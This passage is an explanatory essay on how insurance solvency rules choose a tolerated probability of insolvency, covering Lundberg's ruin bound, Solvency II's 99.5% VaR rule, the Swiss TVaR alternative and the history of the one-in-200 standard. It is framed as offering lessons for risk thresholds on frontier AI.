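# Choosing a tolerable probability of insolvency: insurance solvency rules and their lessons for frontier AI

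## Insurers, capital and the probability of ruin

Solvency rules set how much money an insurer must hold beyond what it expects to pay out in claims. More money makes failure less likely but never impossible, so every such rule explicitly or implicitly sets an acceptable probability of failure. The European Union has written that probability into law. Solvency II, its rulebook for insurers, requires a company to hold enough to survive all but the worst year in 200. Rating agencies and regulators elsewhere have chosen other probabilities.

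Some researchers now ask the same question about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) warn that these models may pose severe risks to public safety and economic stability through deliberate misuse and unintended failures. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) ask what level of such risk is acceptable, and discuss expressing it as an explicit limit on the likelihood of a given harm.

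### Premiums first, claims later

Most businesses pay for materials and labour before they collect from customers. An insurer collects the premium first and pays any claims months or decades later, so it does not know what a policy will cost when it sells it. *Insurance and financial stability* (French, Vital and Minot, 2015) calls this arrangement the inverted production cycle.

An insurer may be tempted to win customers by charging too little, or to chase returns with risky investments, because any losses will appear only years later. *The rationale for the prudential regulation and supervision of insurers* (Debbage and Dickinson, 2013) treats this as one of the main reasons to supervise insurers. Customers are poorly placed to prevent it, since many cannot judge an insurer's finances and buy the cheapest cover.

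The insurer's balance sheet shows what stands between a bad year and unpaid claims. On one side are its assets, mostly investments that it bought with premiums. On the other side the largest item is its technical provisions, the amount it sets aside for the claims it expects to pay, plus a margin. It also has ordinary debts. Capital, which Solvency II calls own funds, is whatever remains of the assets after provisions and debts. Here is a made-up insurer with €100 million of assets:

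| Assets | € million | Liabilities and capital | € million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investments | 62 | Technical provisions | 78 |
| Funds held for unit-linked policies | 24 | Other debts | 12 |
| Other assets | 14 | Capital | 10 |
| **Total** | **100** | **Total** | **100** |

The capital figure is invented, but the other proportions are realistic. EIOPA, the European Union's insurance and pensions authority, reports that technical provisions made up 86.6% of the liabilities of European insurance groups in mid-2025, and the asset mix in the table follows the same data. (In a unit-linked policy the customer's savings rise and fall with a fund, so the customer carries the investment risk.)

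Suppose the insurer has underestimated its future claims by 8%. It must raise its provisions by about €6 million, which reduces its capital to €4 million. If its investments also fall by 8%, it loses another €5 million, more than the capital it has left. Neither loss is far-fetched, but together they ruin the insurer, meaning that they use up its capital.

### Who pays when an insurer fails

An insurer is insolvent when its liabilities exceed its assets or when it cannot pay claims as they fall due. The supervisor usually bars it from selling new policies, and the company then gradually works through its old ones, a process called run-off. Every policyholder gets paid if the money lasts, but often nobody can tell in advance whether it will. French and colleagues counted more than 100 British insurers in solvent run-off in 2015. Another 28, nearly all general insurers, were in insolvent run-off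 with claims protected by the national compensation scheme.

The owners lose first, because the capital is their stake. Any remaining shortfall falls on policyholders, including many who have no claim pending. Debbage and Dickinson give the example of a life insurance customer whose health has worsened since taking out the policy and who will pay far more for a new one. A motorist may not drive until they have new cover. *Insurance Guarantee Schemes* (2026), a factsheet from the European consumer organisation BEUC, reports that the liquidation of the life insurer FWU affected about 120,000 policyholders in Italy, 30,000 in France and 12,000 in Belgium.

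Many countries have a guarantee scheme, a fund that compensates customers of failed insurers. The British scheme, as French and colleagues described it in 2015, paid 100% of claims on life policies and on compulsory cover such as third-party motor insurance, and 90% on most other general policies. It raises the money through levies on the surviving insurers, which had no part in the failure. Finance Finland's *No need to set up an EU-wide insurance guarantee scheme* objects that in countries with only a few large insurers, this could spread the financial trouble to the survivors. BEUC thinks policyholders ultimately bear the costs of a guarantee scheme, which would mean that careful insurers' customers help to pay for careless insurers' failures.

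Protection in the European Union also depends on where the insurer is registered. FWU was registered in Luxembourg, and EIOPA (2026) noted that its customers in other countries were not covered by their own countries' guarantee schemes. In September 2026 EIOPA advised the European Commission to set minimum common standards, calling the current arrangement a patchwork in which some countries have no scheme.

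Taxpayers are supposed to cover an insurer's losses only as a last resort, but governments have sometimes called on them first. When the American group AIG came close to collapse in 2008, the US Treasury provided almost £49 billion and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York committed a further £78 billion, according to French and colleagues. AIG's trouble came from derivatives and securities lending, not from its ordinary insurance business. *Why do insurers fail?* (de Bandt and Overton, 2020) reports that the Dutch insurer Aegon needed $3.7 billion from its government in the same crisis. It also cites an earlier estimate that winding up a failed insurer costs three to five times as much as winding up other financial institutions.

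### Lundberg's bound

Filip Lundberg, a Swedish actuary who later ran several insurance companies, gave a mathematical form to the question of how much capital is enough. Englund and Martin-Löf's *Lundberg, Ernest Filip Oskar* traces the work from his 1903 doctoral thesis, which described an insurer's total claims as a random process, to his 1926 study of the probability of ruin. Lundberg wrote mostly in Swedish and in a private notation that many readers could not follow. Harald Cramér deciphered it and turned the work into a coherent theory, which is why the model is called the Cramér–Lundberg model.

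The model follows an insurer's capital over time:

U(t) = u + ct − S(t)

Here u is the starting capital, c is the premium income per unit of time, and S(t) is the total of all claims up to time t. Claims arrive at random times at an average rate λ, and their sizes are drawn independently from the same distribution, with mean m. Ruin happens the first time U(t) drops below zero.

Average claims per unit of time are λm. Unless premiums exceed that, ruin is eventually certain, however large u is. Actuaries therefore write the premium rate as c = (1 + θ)λm, where the loading θ is the proportion charged on top of expected claims.

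Lundberg's result is that the probability of ruin at any time in the future, written ψ(u), obeys

ψ(u) ≤ exp(−Ru)

The number R, the adjustment coefficient, summarises how safe the business is apart from its starting capital. It is the one positive solution of

M(R) = 1 + (1 + θ)mR

where M(R) is the average of exp(RX) over all possible claim sizes X. A higher loading raises R. A greater chance of very large claims lowers it.

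This equation picks out the R for which the average value of exp(−RU(t)) stays constant over time. That quantity starts at exp(−Ru), is never negative, and is above 1 at the moment of ruin, because U is then negative. If the probability of ruin were greater than exp(−Ru), the average would have to rise above exp(−Ru), so the probability of ruin is at most exp(−Ru).

Fang, in *MTH5126 Statistics for Insurance*, a lecture course at Queen Mary University of London, works through a small case. Claims average £500 and follow an exponential distribution, in which large claims grow steadily rarer but have no maximum. The loading is 30% and the starting capital £1,000. For exponential claims M(R) = 1/(1 − 500R), so the equation becomes

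(1 − 500R)(1 + 650R) = 1

which gives R = 150/325,000, or about 0.000462. The bound is then exp(−0.462), about 0.63. With capital worth two average claims, the insurer can be sure only that its probability of eventual ruin is no more than 63%.

Exponential claims are convenient because an exact answer exists as well. Chen (2026), in *M8 Ruin Models*, gives a formula that reduces to ψ(u) = exp(−Ru)/(1 + θ), or about 48% here. More capital changes the picture quickly:

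| Starting capital | Lundberg's bound | Exact probability of ruin |
|---|---|---|
| £0 | 100% | 77% |
| £1,000 | 63% | 48% |
| £5,000 | 9.9% | 7.7% |
| £10,000 | 0.99% | 0.76% |
| £20,000 | 0.0098% | 0.0075% |

Every extra £1,500 or so of capital halves the bound on the probability of ruin. The insurer needs about £11,480 to bring the bound down to one in 200, and roughly £5,000 more to bring it down to one in 2,000.

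Fang's insurer receives 15 claims a month on average and so earns £9,750 a month in premiums, which means that capital worth only five or six weeks' premiums would limit its chance of *ever* failing to one in 200. That is suspiciously little, and the reason is what the model leaves out. It assumes that claims are independent, so no storm damages a thousand roofs on one night. It also assumes that investments never lose value and that the insurer knows the true average claim and charges accordingly. French and colleagues name two British insurers, Fire, Auto and Marine and Drake Insurance, that failed mainly because they had charged too little. De Bandt and Overton, drawing on earlier work by Plantin and Rochet, trace many failures to bad decisions, from negligence to fraud, made several years before the collapse, and neither λ nor m reflects such decisions.

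The bound also holds only if very large claims are rare enough for M(R) to be finite. For many distributions that actuaries use for big losses, M(R) is infinite at every positive R, so no adjustment coefficient exists, and the probability of ruin shrinks far more slowly as capital grows. *On multivariate modifications of Cramer Lundberg risk model with constant intensities* (2018) describes the condition behind a closely related approximation as very restrictive, and finds that most distributions encountered in practice do not satisfy it.

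### Why some probability always remains

The probability of ruin in the table's exact column never reaches zero, and no finite amount of capital would make it zero. If losses have no upper limit, there is always some chance of a loss bigger than the capital and all the premiums collected so far.

Real policies usually have limits, so an insurer could in principle hold enough for the worst case. An insurer that covers 10,000 houses for €300,000 each, at an annual premium of €300 per house, collects €3 million a year and could face claims of €3 billion. To rule out ruin from claims, the insurer's owners would have to set aside the equivalent of a thousand years of premiums, and those assets could still lose value. Nobody would offer insurance on those terms at a price that customers would pay.

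Any workable amount of capital therefore leaves some probability of failure. A rule that never mentions probability, such as one that requires capital equal to a fixed share of premiums, still allows some probability of failure but leaves the reader to work out what it is. The British insurance supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority (2023), is open about accepting some risk of failure and states that it does not seek to run "a zero-failure regime".

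### Tolerated and estimated probabilities

"Probability of insolvency" can mean either an estimated probability or a tolerated one. An estimated probability is a claim about how likely an insurer is to fail, given its assets and liabilities, and it can be wrong. A tolerated probability is the highest probability that a rule or a decision-maker accepts. Because it is a choice, no record of failures can prove it false, though it can be foolish or too expensive to meet.

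Another of Fang's exercises shows the difference between estimating the probability of ruin and deciding what probability is tolerable. A small insurer will have £500,000 available for the coming year's claims, after adding its premiums to its capital and paying its expenses. It expects claims of £350,000, with a standard deviation of £100,000. If claims follow a normal distribution, the estimated probability that they exceed £500,000 is 6.7%, or one in 15. Whether that is acceptable is a separate judgement. A supervisor who tolerates one in 200 will demand more capital, while one who tolerates one in ten will not, even if both accept the estimate. Two actuaries could also agree on the tolerable probability but disagree about the estimate. If one of them put the standard deviation at £150,000, the insurer's estimated chance of failing within the year would be 16%.

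Lundberg's formula gives an upper limit on the probability of ruin for a given amount of capital. It can also be solved for the capital needed to meet a tolerated probability α, u = ln(1/α)/R, which is where the £11,480 came from. *On multivariate modifications of Cramer Lundberg risk model with constant intensities* instead fixes both α and the capital and solves for the premium. If Fang's first insurer had only £5,000 and still wanted to keep its probability of ruin to one in 200, it would have to raise its loading from 30% to about 113%. A lower tolerance therefore requires either more capital from the owners or higher premiums from the customers.

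An insurer that works backwards from α to its capital also carries every error in R into the answer. Suppose the insurer with £11,480 has assumed an average claim of £500 when the true figure is £550, and its premiums stay the same. R falls from 0.000462 to 0.000280, and the upper bound on its probability of ruin rises from 0.5% to 4%. A 10% error in the average claim has made the bound eight times as high, even though the insurer still holds exactly the capital it calculated for a tolerated probability of one in 200.

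## How a tolerated probability becomes a capital requirement

Lundberg's formula converts a tolerated probability into a sum of money in one line, but only because it rests on assumptions about what counts as failure and how claims are distributed. Legislators must make these choices explicitly. They must define failure and the period in which it may happen, choose a way to measure losses, specify how insurers calculate the capital they need, and give supervisors powers to act when an insurer falls short.

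### What counts as ruin

Article 101 of the European Union's Solvency II directive, *Directive 2009/138/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009), sets an insurer's Solvency Capital Requirement (SCR) equal to the 99.5% Value-at-Risk of its own funds over one year. An insurer must therefore start the year with enough capital that its chance of losing all of it by the end of the year is at most 0.5%.

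An insurer can lose all its capital without leaving any claim unpaid. The made-up insurer in the previous section, with assets of €100 million and capital of €10 million, reaches ruin when its assets fall to €90 million. That €90 million still covers its other debts of €12 million and its technical provisions of €78 million, including the margin, and many of the claims will arrive only years later.

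The *Technical document on the Swiss Solvency Test* (2006), by the Federal Office of Private Insurance, then the Swiss supervisor, explains that another insurer or an investor would be willing to take over an insurer's policies while its assets exceed the expected claims plus the margin. Once the assets no longer cover the full margin, nobody would, and the policyholders are left with the risk that claims exceed expectations. If the assets fall further, they do not cover even the expected claims. Under Solvency II, policyholders begin to carry the risk of higher claims when the insurer's capital runs out. The 0.5% is therefore the tolerated probability of reaching that point, and the probability that policyholders lose money should be lower.

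Article 101 also limits which losses count. The SCR covers the insurer's existing policies and those it expects to sell over the next 12 months. For existing policies it covers only unexpected losses, because the technical provisions already contain the expected ones. The risks covered include insurance claims, investments, defaults by debtors, and operational failures such as legal trouble. The SCR counts only "quantifiable" risks, and it leaves out strategic decisions and damage to reputation. This is a large gap, given how many failures de Bandt and Overton traced to bad decisions by managers.

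### What the one-year horizon hides

An insurer can turn some of its assets into cash within days, but its promises may bind it for decades. The Swiss Solvency Test measures risk over one year, which the Federal Office of Private Insurance explains is a convention often used in the industry. The Office's *White Paper of the Swiss Solvency Test* (2004) also ties this period to a goal that, even after a very bad year, an insurer should on average have enough left for another company to take over its policies.

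A one-year horizon includes losses on payments due decades later if the insurer learns of those losses within the year. If new data in June show that pensioners will live longer than expected, a life insurer must raise its provisions that same year for pensions it will pay in 2060, and the whole loss counts at once. The horizon excludes losses caused by information that arrives in later years.

Those later years add up. If an insurer has a 0.5% chance of ruin in every year, its chance of ruin at some time in n years is

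1 − 0.995ⁿ

A 0.5% annual probability of ruin compounds to about 4.9% over 10 years, 22% over 50 and 63% over 200. Someone who takes out a pension policy at 35 and draws on it until 85 depends on the insurer for 50 years, and probably does not think of the insurer as having a one-in-five chance of ruin. To keep the probability over 50 years down to 0.5%, a regulator would have to limit the annual probability to about 1 in 10,000.

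The calculation assumes that the insurer starts each year with exactly the required capital and that a bad year does not make ruin more likely in the next. An insurer with more capital than required has a lower probability of ruin, while one that has just suffered heavy losses may have a higher probability until it rebuilds its capital.

### One insurer in 200 years, or one in 200 insurers

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment report* (2007), which accompanied the Solvency II proposal, gives two interpretations of the 0.5%: a particular insurer would fail once every 200 years, or one insurer in every 200 would fail each year.

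Following one insurer through 200 years means assuming that its risks stay the same. The Federal Office of Private Insurance makes this point about the phrase "century event", which it accepts for meteorite impacts but not for neck injuries in road traffic or for avalanche damage in valleys where people keep building. Frezal (2017), in *Insurance Regulation*, notes that 200 years ago Europe was just emerging from the Napoleonic Wars and nobody had invented the car. No insurer has had 200 comparable years. Even if risks stayed the same, "once every 200 years" would be only an average. Over two centuries, an insurer would have a 37% chance of having no ruinous year and a 26% chance of having two or more.

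Counting insurers within a single year avoids the problem of a changing world, but it assumes that every insurer holds exactly the required capital. It is also a poor guide to any particular year unless insurers fail independently. Suppose a country has 1,000 insurers and an average of five fail each year. If their failures are unrelated, between one and ten will fail in about 98% of years. If they all own the same shares and insure the same coast, there may be no failures for 199 years, and then all 1,000 may fail at once. The average is five a year in both cases, but a guarantee scheme funded by the surviving insurers could work only if failures are unrelated.

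Real insurance markets lie somewhere in between. In *What is a 1-in-200?*, Heath, Campbell and colleagues (2009) argue that any definition of a one-in-200 event must allow for shocks that hit many parts of an insurer, or the whole market, together. Regulators can make such shocks worse. The Federal Office of Private Insurance warns that if a regulator prescribes the same pricing assumptions for all insurers, they all become vulnerable to the same mistake.

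### Value-at-Risk and Tail Value-at-Risk

Let L be the amount of capital that an insurer loses over the year, with a gain counting as a negative loss. Its Value-at-Risk at confidence level p is

VaRₚ(L) = the smallest x for which P(L ≤ x) ≥ p

The SCR is this number at p = 99.5%. Tail Value-at-Risk (TVaR), which many authors call expected shortfall, is the average of all the VaRs from level p upwards:

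TVaRₚ(L) = 1/(1 − p) × ∫ VaRᵤ(L) du, with u running from p to 1

The TVaR at level p is the average loss in the worst 1 − p of outcomes when losses vary continuously. If an actuary simulates 1,000 possible versions of next year and ranks them by loss, the 99.5% VaR is roughly the fifth-worst loss, and the 99% TVaR is the average of the ten worst.

Civile.it's *Guida alla proposta di direttiva denominata «Solvency II»* (2007), which reproduces the Commission's questions and answers on the proposal, describes the 99.5% VaR as the worst loss one would expect in a single year over the next 200. This official description is easy to misread, because there is a 63% chance of at least one bigger loss in 200 years. VaR also doesn't measure how much bigger that loss could be.

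If an insurer's yearly loss follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of €40 million, its 99.5% VaR is 2.576 standard deviations, or €103 million. If the loss instead follows a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation, the distribution is still symmetric, but extreme outcomes are much more common.

| Measure | Normal, € million | Student t, € million |
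|---|---|---|
| 99% VaR | 93 | 105 |
| 99.5% VaR | 103 | 135 |
| 99% TVaR | 107 | 162 |
| 99.5% TVaR | 116 | 206 |

Both columns have the same standard deviation, so an actuary who looked only at how much results usually vary could easily choose the wrong distribution. If results actually follow the Student t distribution, an insurer that assumes a normal distribution and holds €103 million has about a 1-in-95 chance of insolvency each year instead of 1 in 200.

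VaR also fixes the probability of ruin but ignores how much money is missing afterwards, a weakness that better data would not cure. An insurer can add enormous potential losses without raising its VaR by selling policies that pay out only in the worst 0.5% of years. *A Note on the Appropriate Choice of Risk Measures in the Solvency Assessment of Insurance Companies* calls this a significant drawback, because a company can keep meeting its capital requirement while its customers' potential shortfall grows to an unsatisfactory level.

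VaR can even penalise insurers for pooling their risks. Suppose that two insurers each have a 0.4% chance of losing €100 million and otherwise lose nothing. The 99.5% VaR of each is zero, because 0.4% is less than 0.5%. If they merge and their losses are independent, the chance of at least one loss is about 0.8%, and the VaR of the merged company is €100 million. The 99% TVaR is €40 million for each insurer and €80 million for the merged company, so the merger leaves the total TVaR unchanged.

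### Why Brussels and Bern chose differently

The European Commission knew of these objections in 2007 and called TVaR excellent in theory. It still preferred VaR because VaR is easy to understand and most insurers and the banking industry already used it. TVaR would have cost the industry more to introduce, and the Commission thought it difficult to implement properly, so modelling errors could harm policyholders. It made VaR the benchmark but let insurers with their own models use another measure if they gave policyholders equivalent protection.

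The Swiss supervisor, the Federal Office of Private Insurance, chose the 99% TVaR. It expected real insurance losses to include a few extremely large but very unlikely ones, and wanted a measure that reflects their size. It also reported that TVaR is more stable than VaR in practice. This may be because VaR can jump when a probability changes slightly. In the example of the two merging insurers, a rise from just under 0.5% to just over it could move VaR from zero to €100 million, while TVaR would rise gradually.

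The Swiss test became binding in 2011, and the European Union has recognised it as equivalent to its own rules since 2016, according to the IMF. *Circular 2017/3 SST* (2016), from the present Swiss supervisor, FINMA, kept the 99% level as the default. The circular required an insurer to hold enough capital that, on average across the worst 1% of outcomes, it would end the year with its margin for a takeover intact.

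The table partly supports both sides. Moving from the normal distribution to the Student t raises the 99.5% VaR by 31% and the 99% TVaR by 52%. TVaR therefore depends more heavily on an assumption about rare losses that an insurer can hardly test, as the Commission feared. Emmer, Kratz and Tasche (2013), in *What is the best risk measure in practice?*, add that TVaR is harder to backtest, or check against actual results. But the extra sensitivity comes from the losses that would leave policyholders with the largest shortfall, and using VaR, which ignores the size of those losses, leaves the insurer just as uncertain about them.

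A VaR rule sets the same probability of ruin for every insurer, whereas under a TVaR rule that probability depends on the distribution of losses. The Commission observed that one could lower the confidence level of a TVaR rule until it gave the same probability of ruin as VaR, but the level needed differs between distributions. To match the 99.5% VaR in the example, it would have to be about 98.7% for the normal distribution and 98.3% for the Student t. An insurer that holds capital equal to its 99% TVaR has a one-in-260 chance of ruin with normal losses and a one-in-335 chance with the Student t. A regulator who wants every insurer to have the same probability of ruin therefore needs VaR, while one who cares more about the size of the shortfall has to let that probability vary.

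### The standard formula

Few insurers can estimate the distribution of their total loss well enough to identify its worst 0.5%. Solvency II therefore provides a standard formula that divides the total into separate risks. For some risks, the insurer multiplies a measure of its exposure by a fixed factor; for others, it calculates how a prescribed scenario, such as a fall in share prices, would affect its capital. Regulators try to set each factor and scenario to represent a one-in-200-year loss, a task known as calibration.

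The European Commission explains the mixture as a compromise. Factors are simple but miss many of the differences between insurers. Scenarios are more sensitive to an insurer's particular risks but take more work to run, and it is hard to find one that is a realistic worst case for nearly every company.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35* (2015) requires an insurer to assume in each scenario that its managers do nothing while the shock unfolds. The insurer may count contracts that reduce its loss, such as reinsurance, if they meet certain conditions. If a scenario would increase its capital, the insurer must record the effect as zero, so it cannot use the gain to lower its requirement for another scenario.

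Suppose an insurer owns €150 million of shares. In a 2006 trial of the formula, the European supervisors used a 40% fall in share prices and a 20% fall in property prices. Some of those consulted thought both falls were too severe, partly because insurers often hold shares to match long-term promises. A 40% fall in share prices would cost this insurer €60 million. Suppose also that the formula gives a figure of €80 million for the risk of unexpectedly high claims.

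Adding the two gives €140 million, but that would be too much unless the worst year for shares were always the worst year for claims as well. The formula instead combines them through a correlation ρ:

combined requirement = √(60² + 80² + 2ρ × 60 × 80)

| Correlation between the two risks | Combined requirement, € million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 111 |
| 0.5 | 122 |
| 1 | 140 |

With many risks, the formula multiplies the two requirements in every pair together and by their correlation, adds up the results and takes the square root. Regulators prescribe the correlations. If they set ρ at 0.25 when it should be 0.5, this insurer holds about €10 million too little capital.

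The square-root formula is exact when both losses are normal with a mean of zero, because each VaR is then 2.576 standard deviations and standard deviations combine by the same formula. For other distributions, the formula is generally an approximation. A single correlation also cannot describe two risks that are unrelated in ordinary years but produce large losses together in a crisis, which is when the capital requirement matters most.

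An insurer that uses the standard formula therefore never estimates its own probability of ruin. It applies stresses and correlations that regulators chose for the industry, so the 99.5% is accurate only to the extent that the insurer resembles the companies the regulators had in mind. Ganado's *Solvency Capital Requirement Calculation* (2014), a summary of EIOPA's paper on the formula's assumptions, acknowledges that the formula may not cover every material risk of a particular insurer. The European Commission also expects amendments to the directive, which apply from 30 January 2027, to make some of the current detailed rules obsolete, including those on long-term investments in shares.

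An insurer can instead ask its supervisor to approve an internal model, which replaces some or all of the prescribed stresses and correlations with the insurer's own estimates. Faiz and Cadoni explain in *The Calibration Standards* that such a model may use a different period or risk measure from Article 101 if the insurer can show that it gives policyholders equivalent protection. An internal model can fit an unusual insurer far better than the standard formula. The Federal Office of Private Insurance also hoped that insurers would manage their risks better if doing so lowered their capital requirement. But the prospect of a lower requirement also gives insurers a reason to prefer a model that understates their risks, so the supervisor has to judge the model as well as its result.

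### What happens when capital falls short

A supervisor who waited until an insurer had lost all its capital would have few options left. Solvency II therefore sets a second, lower threshold, the Minimum Capital Requirement (MCR). Supervisors gain stronger powers as an insurer's capital falls from the SCR towards the MCR. The Commission calls this the "ladder of supervisory intervention".

The MCR needs a simpler calculation than the SCR because an insurer whose capital falls below the MCR may lose its licence. The European Commission pointed out in 2007 that if the MCR were just a percentage of the SCR, a national court might have to check every assumption behind the SCR before a supervisor could close a company. CEIOPS, the committee of supervisors that preceded EIOPA, later set out linear formulas for the MCR.

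The European Union's directive gives the following deadlines and powers:

| | Capital below the SCR | Capital below the MCR |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to the supervisor | Immediately, including when a breach threatens within three months | The same |
| Insurer's plan | Recovery plan within two months | Short-term finance scheme within one month |
| Time to comply | Six months, with a possible extension of three | Three months |
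| Control over assets | Supervisor may restrict their use in exceptional circumstances | Supervisor may restrict their use |
| Final step | Further measures if the insurer's position keeps getting worse | Supervisor must withdraw the licence if the scheme is clearly inadequate or the insurer does not carry it out in time |

An insurer can comply by raising capital or by reducing its risks, for example by selling shares or buying more reinsurance. Its plan must include a forecast balance sheet and show where the money will come from. An insurer that loses its licence cannot take on new business, and supervisors must protect the people it already insures.

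If EIOPA declares an exceptional situation, such as a sharp fall in markets that affects a large part of the industry, a supervisor may extend an insurer's six-month deadline by up to seven years. The insurer must then report its progress every three months, and it loses the extension if it makes no significant progress. The longer deadline reduces the danger that many insurers will sell the same assets at once and push prices down further, but it also means that weak insurers can operate below the SCR for years.

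The ladder should make actual ruin rarer than 0.5% a year, and the Commission's answers in Civile.it suggest that it is much rarer, because supervisors must step in as soon as an insurer breaches the SCR. If the earlier insurer with normal losses holds exactly its SCR of €103 million and has an MCR of €40 million, it reaches the MCR after losing €63 million. If those losses build up over several months, as they do when an insurer has charged too little, the supervisor can stop it from paying dividends or selling more underpriced policies while it still has capital.

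Insurers also have a strong reason to hold more capital than the SCR. An insurer that starts the year with exactly its SCR, and has an even chance of a gain or a loss, has roughly a 50% chance of ending the year in breach. With normally distributed losses, holding one and a half times the SCR lowers the probability of ruin from one in 200 to about one in 18,000. With the Student t distribution, the same multiple lowers it only to about one in 640, so the benefit depends heavily on how common extreme losses are.

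Supervisors can help only if they have time to act. In its 2025 review of Swiss supervision, the IMF warned that insurers' appeals could delay urgent measures, because the supervisor has to show why its decision should not be suspended during an appeal. If an earthquake and a market crash cost the example insurer €103 million in a single week, it would fall below both the SCR and the MCR and become insolvent before its first recovery plan was due.

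## How the European Union arrived at one failure in 200 years

The 0.5% is the starting point for the SCR, the stresses in the standard formula and the supervisors' deadlines. The European Commission adopted it as a working assumption in 2005, and the 2009 directive made it law. Europe's earlier solvency rules were also originally based on a probability of ruin, though a much smaller one. By the 1990s supervisors had lost sight of that figure and were debating capital requirements without it.

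### Campagne's three in 10,000

A calculation like Lundberg's needs detailed information about each insurer's policies and reinsurance, which was generally unavailable in the 1950s. As a short cut, the Dutch actuary Cornelis Campagne proposed using the combined results of all the insurers in a country to estimate how much capital would keep the chance of bankruptcy below a chosen level. He applied this idea to life insurers in 1948, and to life and general insurers in a 1961 report for the OECD.

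De Wit and Kastelijn (1980), in *The Solvency Margin in Non-Life Insurance Companies*, reconstructed the Dutch part of the report. Ten general insurers supplied 53 yearly figures for 1952 to 1957. On average, expenses and commission took 53% of premiums and claims took 43%. Campagne fitted a beta distribution to the claims ratios (claims as a share of premiums), which gives a curve that cannot go below zero or above 100%. According to that curve, an insurer's claims would exceed 78% of premiums in only three years out of 10,000. The rest is subtraction:

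premiums left after expenses = 100 − 53 = 47

capital needed = 78 − 47 = 31

According to *An Application of Credibility Theory to Solvency Margins*, an insurer with capital worth 31% of its yearly premiums would survive the next year with a probability of 0.9997. In Solvency II's terms, this is a 99.97% value-at-risk over one year. The tolerated probability of insolvency is about one in 3,300, which is almost 17 times as strict as the present rule of one in 200.

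That precision is doubtful because no claims ratio in the sample was above 66%. The 78% therefore comes entirely from the shape of the curve, and 53 observations are too few to estimate what happens once in 3,300 years. De Wit and Kastelijn also had to infer how widely the ratios varied. With their standard deviation of 8.9 points, the three-in-10,000 level would be nearer 73% than 78%, so Campagne's own curve was probably wider.

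### How the probability disappeared

The first European solvency directives followed in 1973 for general insurers and 1979 for life insurers. The officials who prepared them had heard of ruin probabilities. De Jongh's *The Insurer's Ruin*, a paper for the technical committee working on a solvency measure for the Common Market, explained the concept to non-mathematicians. De Wit and Kastelijn state that the directives' capital rules are based on Campagne's conclusions.

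The directives, however, prescribed a set of percentages. A general insurer needed capital equal to 18% of its premiums or 26% of its claims, whichever was greater, with lower rates for the part of its business above a certain size. According to O'Brien (2006), in *Developing a New Insurance Solvency Regime in the European Union*, the requirement for most life policies was 4% of liabilities plus 0.3% of the sum at risk, which is the payment due on death minus what the insurer had already set aside. De Wit and Kastelijn explain that it seemed natural to set the same requirement for every company because one that reflected each company's own risks would upset relations between competitors.

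The lower European figure left a higher risk of ruin than the Dutch 31% would have. This does not prove that legislators deliberately accepted more risk, because Campagne studied several countries and the Dutch figure was only one result. If the Dutch insurers of the 1950s had held 18% of premiums, claims above 65% of premiums would have ruined them. Claims would exceed that level about once in 125 years on the reconstructed curve, and about once in 50 years on a curve wide enough to produce Campagne's 78%.

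The percentages stayed the same as the business changed. De Wit and Kastelijn repeated the calculation with 213 yearly figures from 71 Dutch insurers for 1976 to 1978. Average expenses had fallen to 30% of premiums, but average claims had risen to 72%, and the standard deviation of claims had more than doubled to 19 percentage points.

| Tolerated probability of ruin in one year | Capital needed in 1976–78, % of premiums |
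|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 45 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 56 |
| 3 in 10,000 | 60 |

Campagne's standard now required almost twice as much capital as before, and more than three times the legal 18%. One of the two curves that De Wit and Kastelijn fitted to the new data gave an insurer with 18% about a one-in-five chance of using up its premiums and capital within a year. This is far too pessimistic as a forecast of failures, because the calculation ignores investment income and reinsurance and mixes well-run insurers with badly run ones. Still, it illustrates how the probability of ruin under a fixed percentage can multiply without any change in the law.

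In 1997 a group of European supervisors under Helmut Müller, a German insurance regulator, reviewed the rules after some 20 years of use. Their report, the Conference of Insurance Supervisory Services' *Solvency of Insurance Undertakings* (1997), explains that the group relied mainly on market observation and did not develop an exact scientific definition. The group saw no reliable statistics to start from, and it wanted rules that outsiders could understand. Most members wanted to keep the 18% and 26%, while a few wanted to double them to 36% and 52%. Without a probability, neither side could say how many failures the extra capital would prevent.

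### A working hypothesis

The European Commission began the Solvency II project in 2000. It commissioned KPMG's *Study into the methodologies to assess the overall financial position of an insurance undertaking* (2002), which criticised the fixed percentages for covering too few risks and ignoring differences between companies. The Commission's *Considerations on the design of a future prudential supervisory system* (2002) describes a two-phase project, with the general design first and the details later.

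By the end of the first phase, the European Commission and the member states had agreed that an insurer's capital should correspond to a specific probability of ruin over a specific period, but they left the choice of both to the second phase. The Commission had also considered updating the old percentages, prescribing adverse scenarios, or copying the American system of capital charges for each risk. It preferred a stated probability partly because this gives the clearest link between what supervisors want to achieve and the capital they demand. That is a good reason to set a probability, but it doesn't support any particular value.

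The 0.5% probability of insolvency over one year appeared in July 2005 as a working hypothesis in a consultation document. The European Commission later gave two reasons for it. The first was that no supervisory regime can prevent every failure, so the confidence level had to be below 100%. This does not justify any particular level below 100%. The second was that a 99.5% VaR roughly matches a BBB rating, a middling grade of financial strength. The Commission cited KPMG's study for this match.

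The comparison with ratings makes the number look less arbitrary but does little to justify it. According to the Commission, the rating agency Standard & Poor's rated insurers BBB if they held 100% to 125% of the capital it considered the minimum, and A if they held 125% to 150%. A legislator who adopts the BBB level therefore adopts the agency's view of the minimum, and the comparison does not explain why that should also be the legal minimum.

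Britain was already using the same pair of standards. At the end of 2004 its regulator, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), introduced a capital test for general insurers that aimed at 99.5% confidence of surviving one year, which O'Brien describes as broadly equivalent to a BBB rating. The test still used percentages, but actuaries had set them with that probability in mind and varied them by type of business. Under the British factors, an insurer with €100 million of premiums, €120 million of provisions, €130 million of bonds and €20 million of shares would have needed about €29 million of capital if it insured private cars and €57 million if it insured satellites. These figures are before any deduction for equalisation provisions (reserves that smooth results between good and bad years). The premium test in the old European rules required about €16 million in both cases.

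British insurers also had to assess their own capital needs at a 99.5% confidence level over one year, or at an equivalent lower level over a longer period. The timing suggests that Britain influenced the European hypothesis of 2005, although both could have taken the figure from the same ratings.

### What the second impact study tested

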